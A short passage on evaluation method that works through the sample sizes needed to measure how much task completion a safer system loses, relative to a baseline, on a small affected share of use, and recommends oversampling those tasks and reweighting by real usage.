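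A random sample of use is not enough to measure both figures. Out of 1,000 random tasks, only about 50 would come from the affected 5%. Suppose the baseline completed 80% of those and the safe system 64%, a relative loss of 20%. The 16-point difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points, treating the two results as independent. With 500 such tasks, the margin would be about 5.5 points. The evaluator should test far more of these tasks than ordinary use contains, then weight the results using records of real use.
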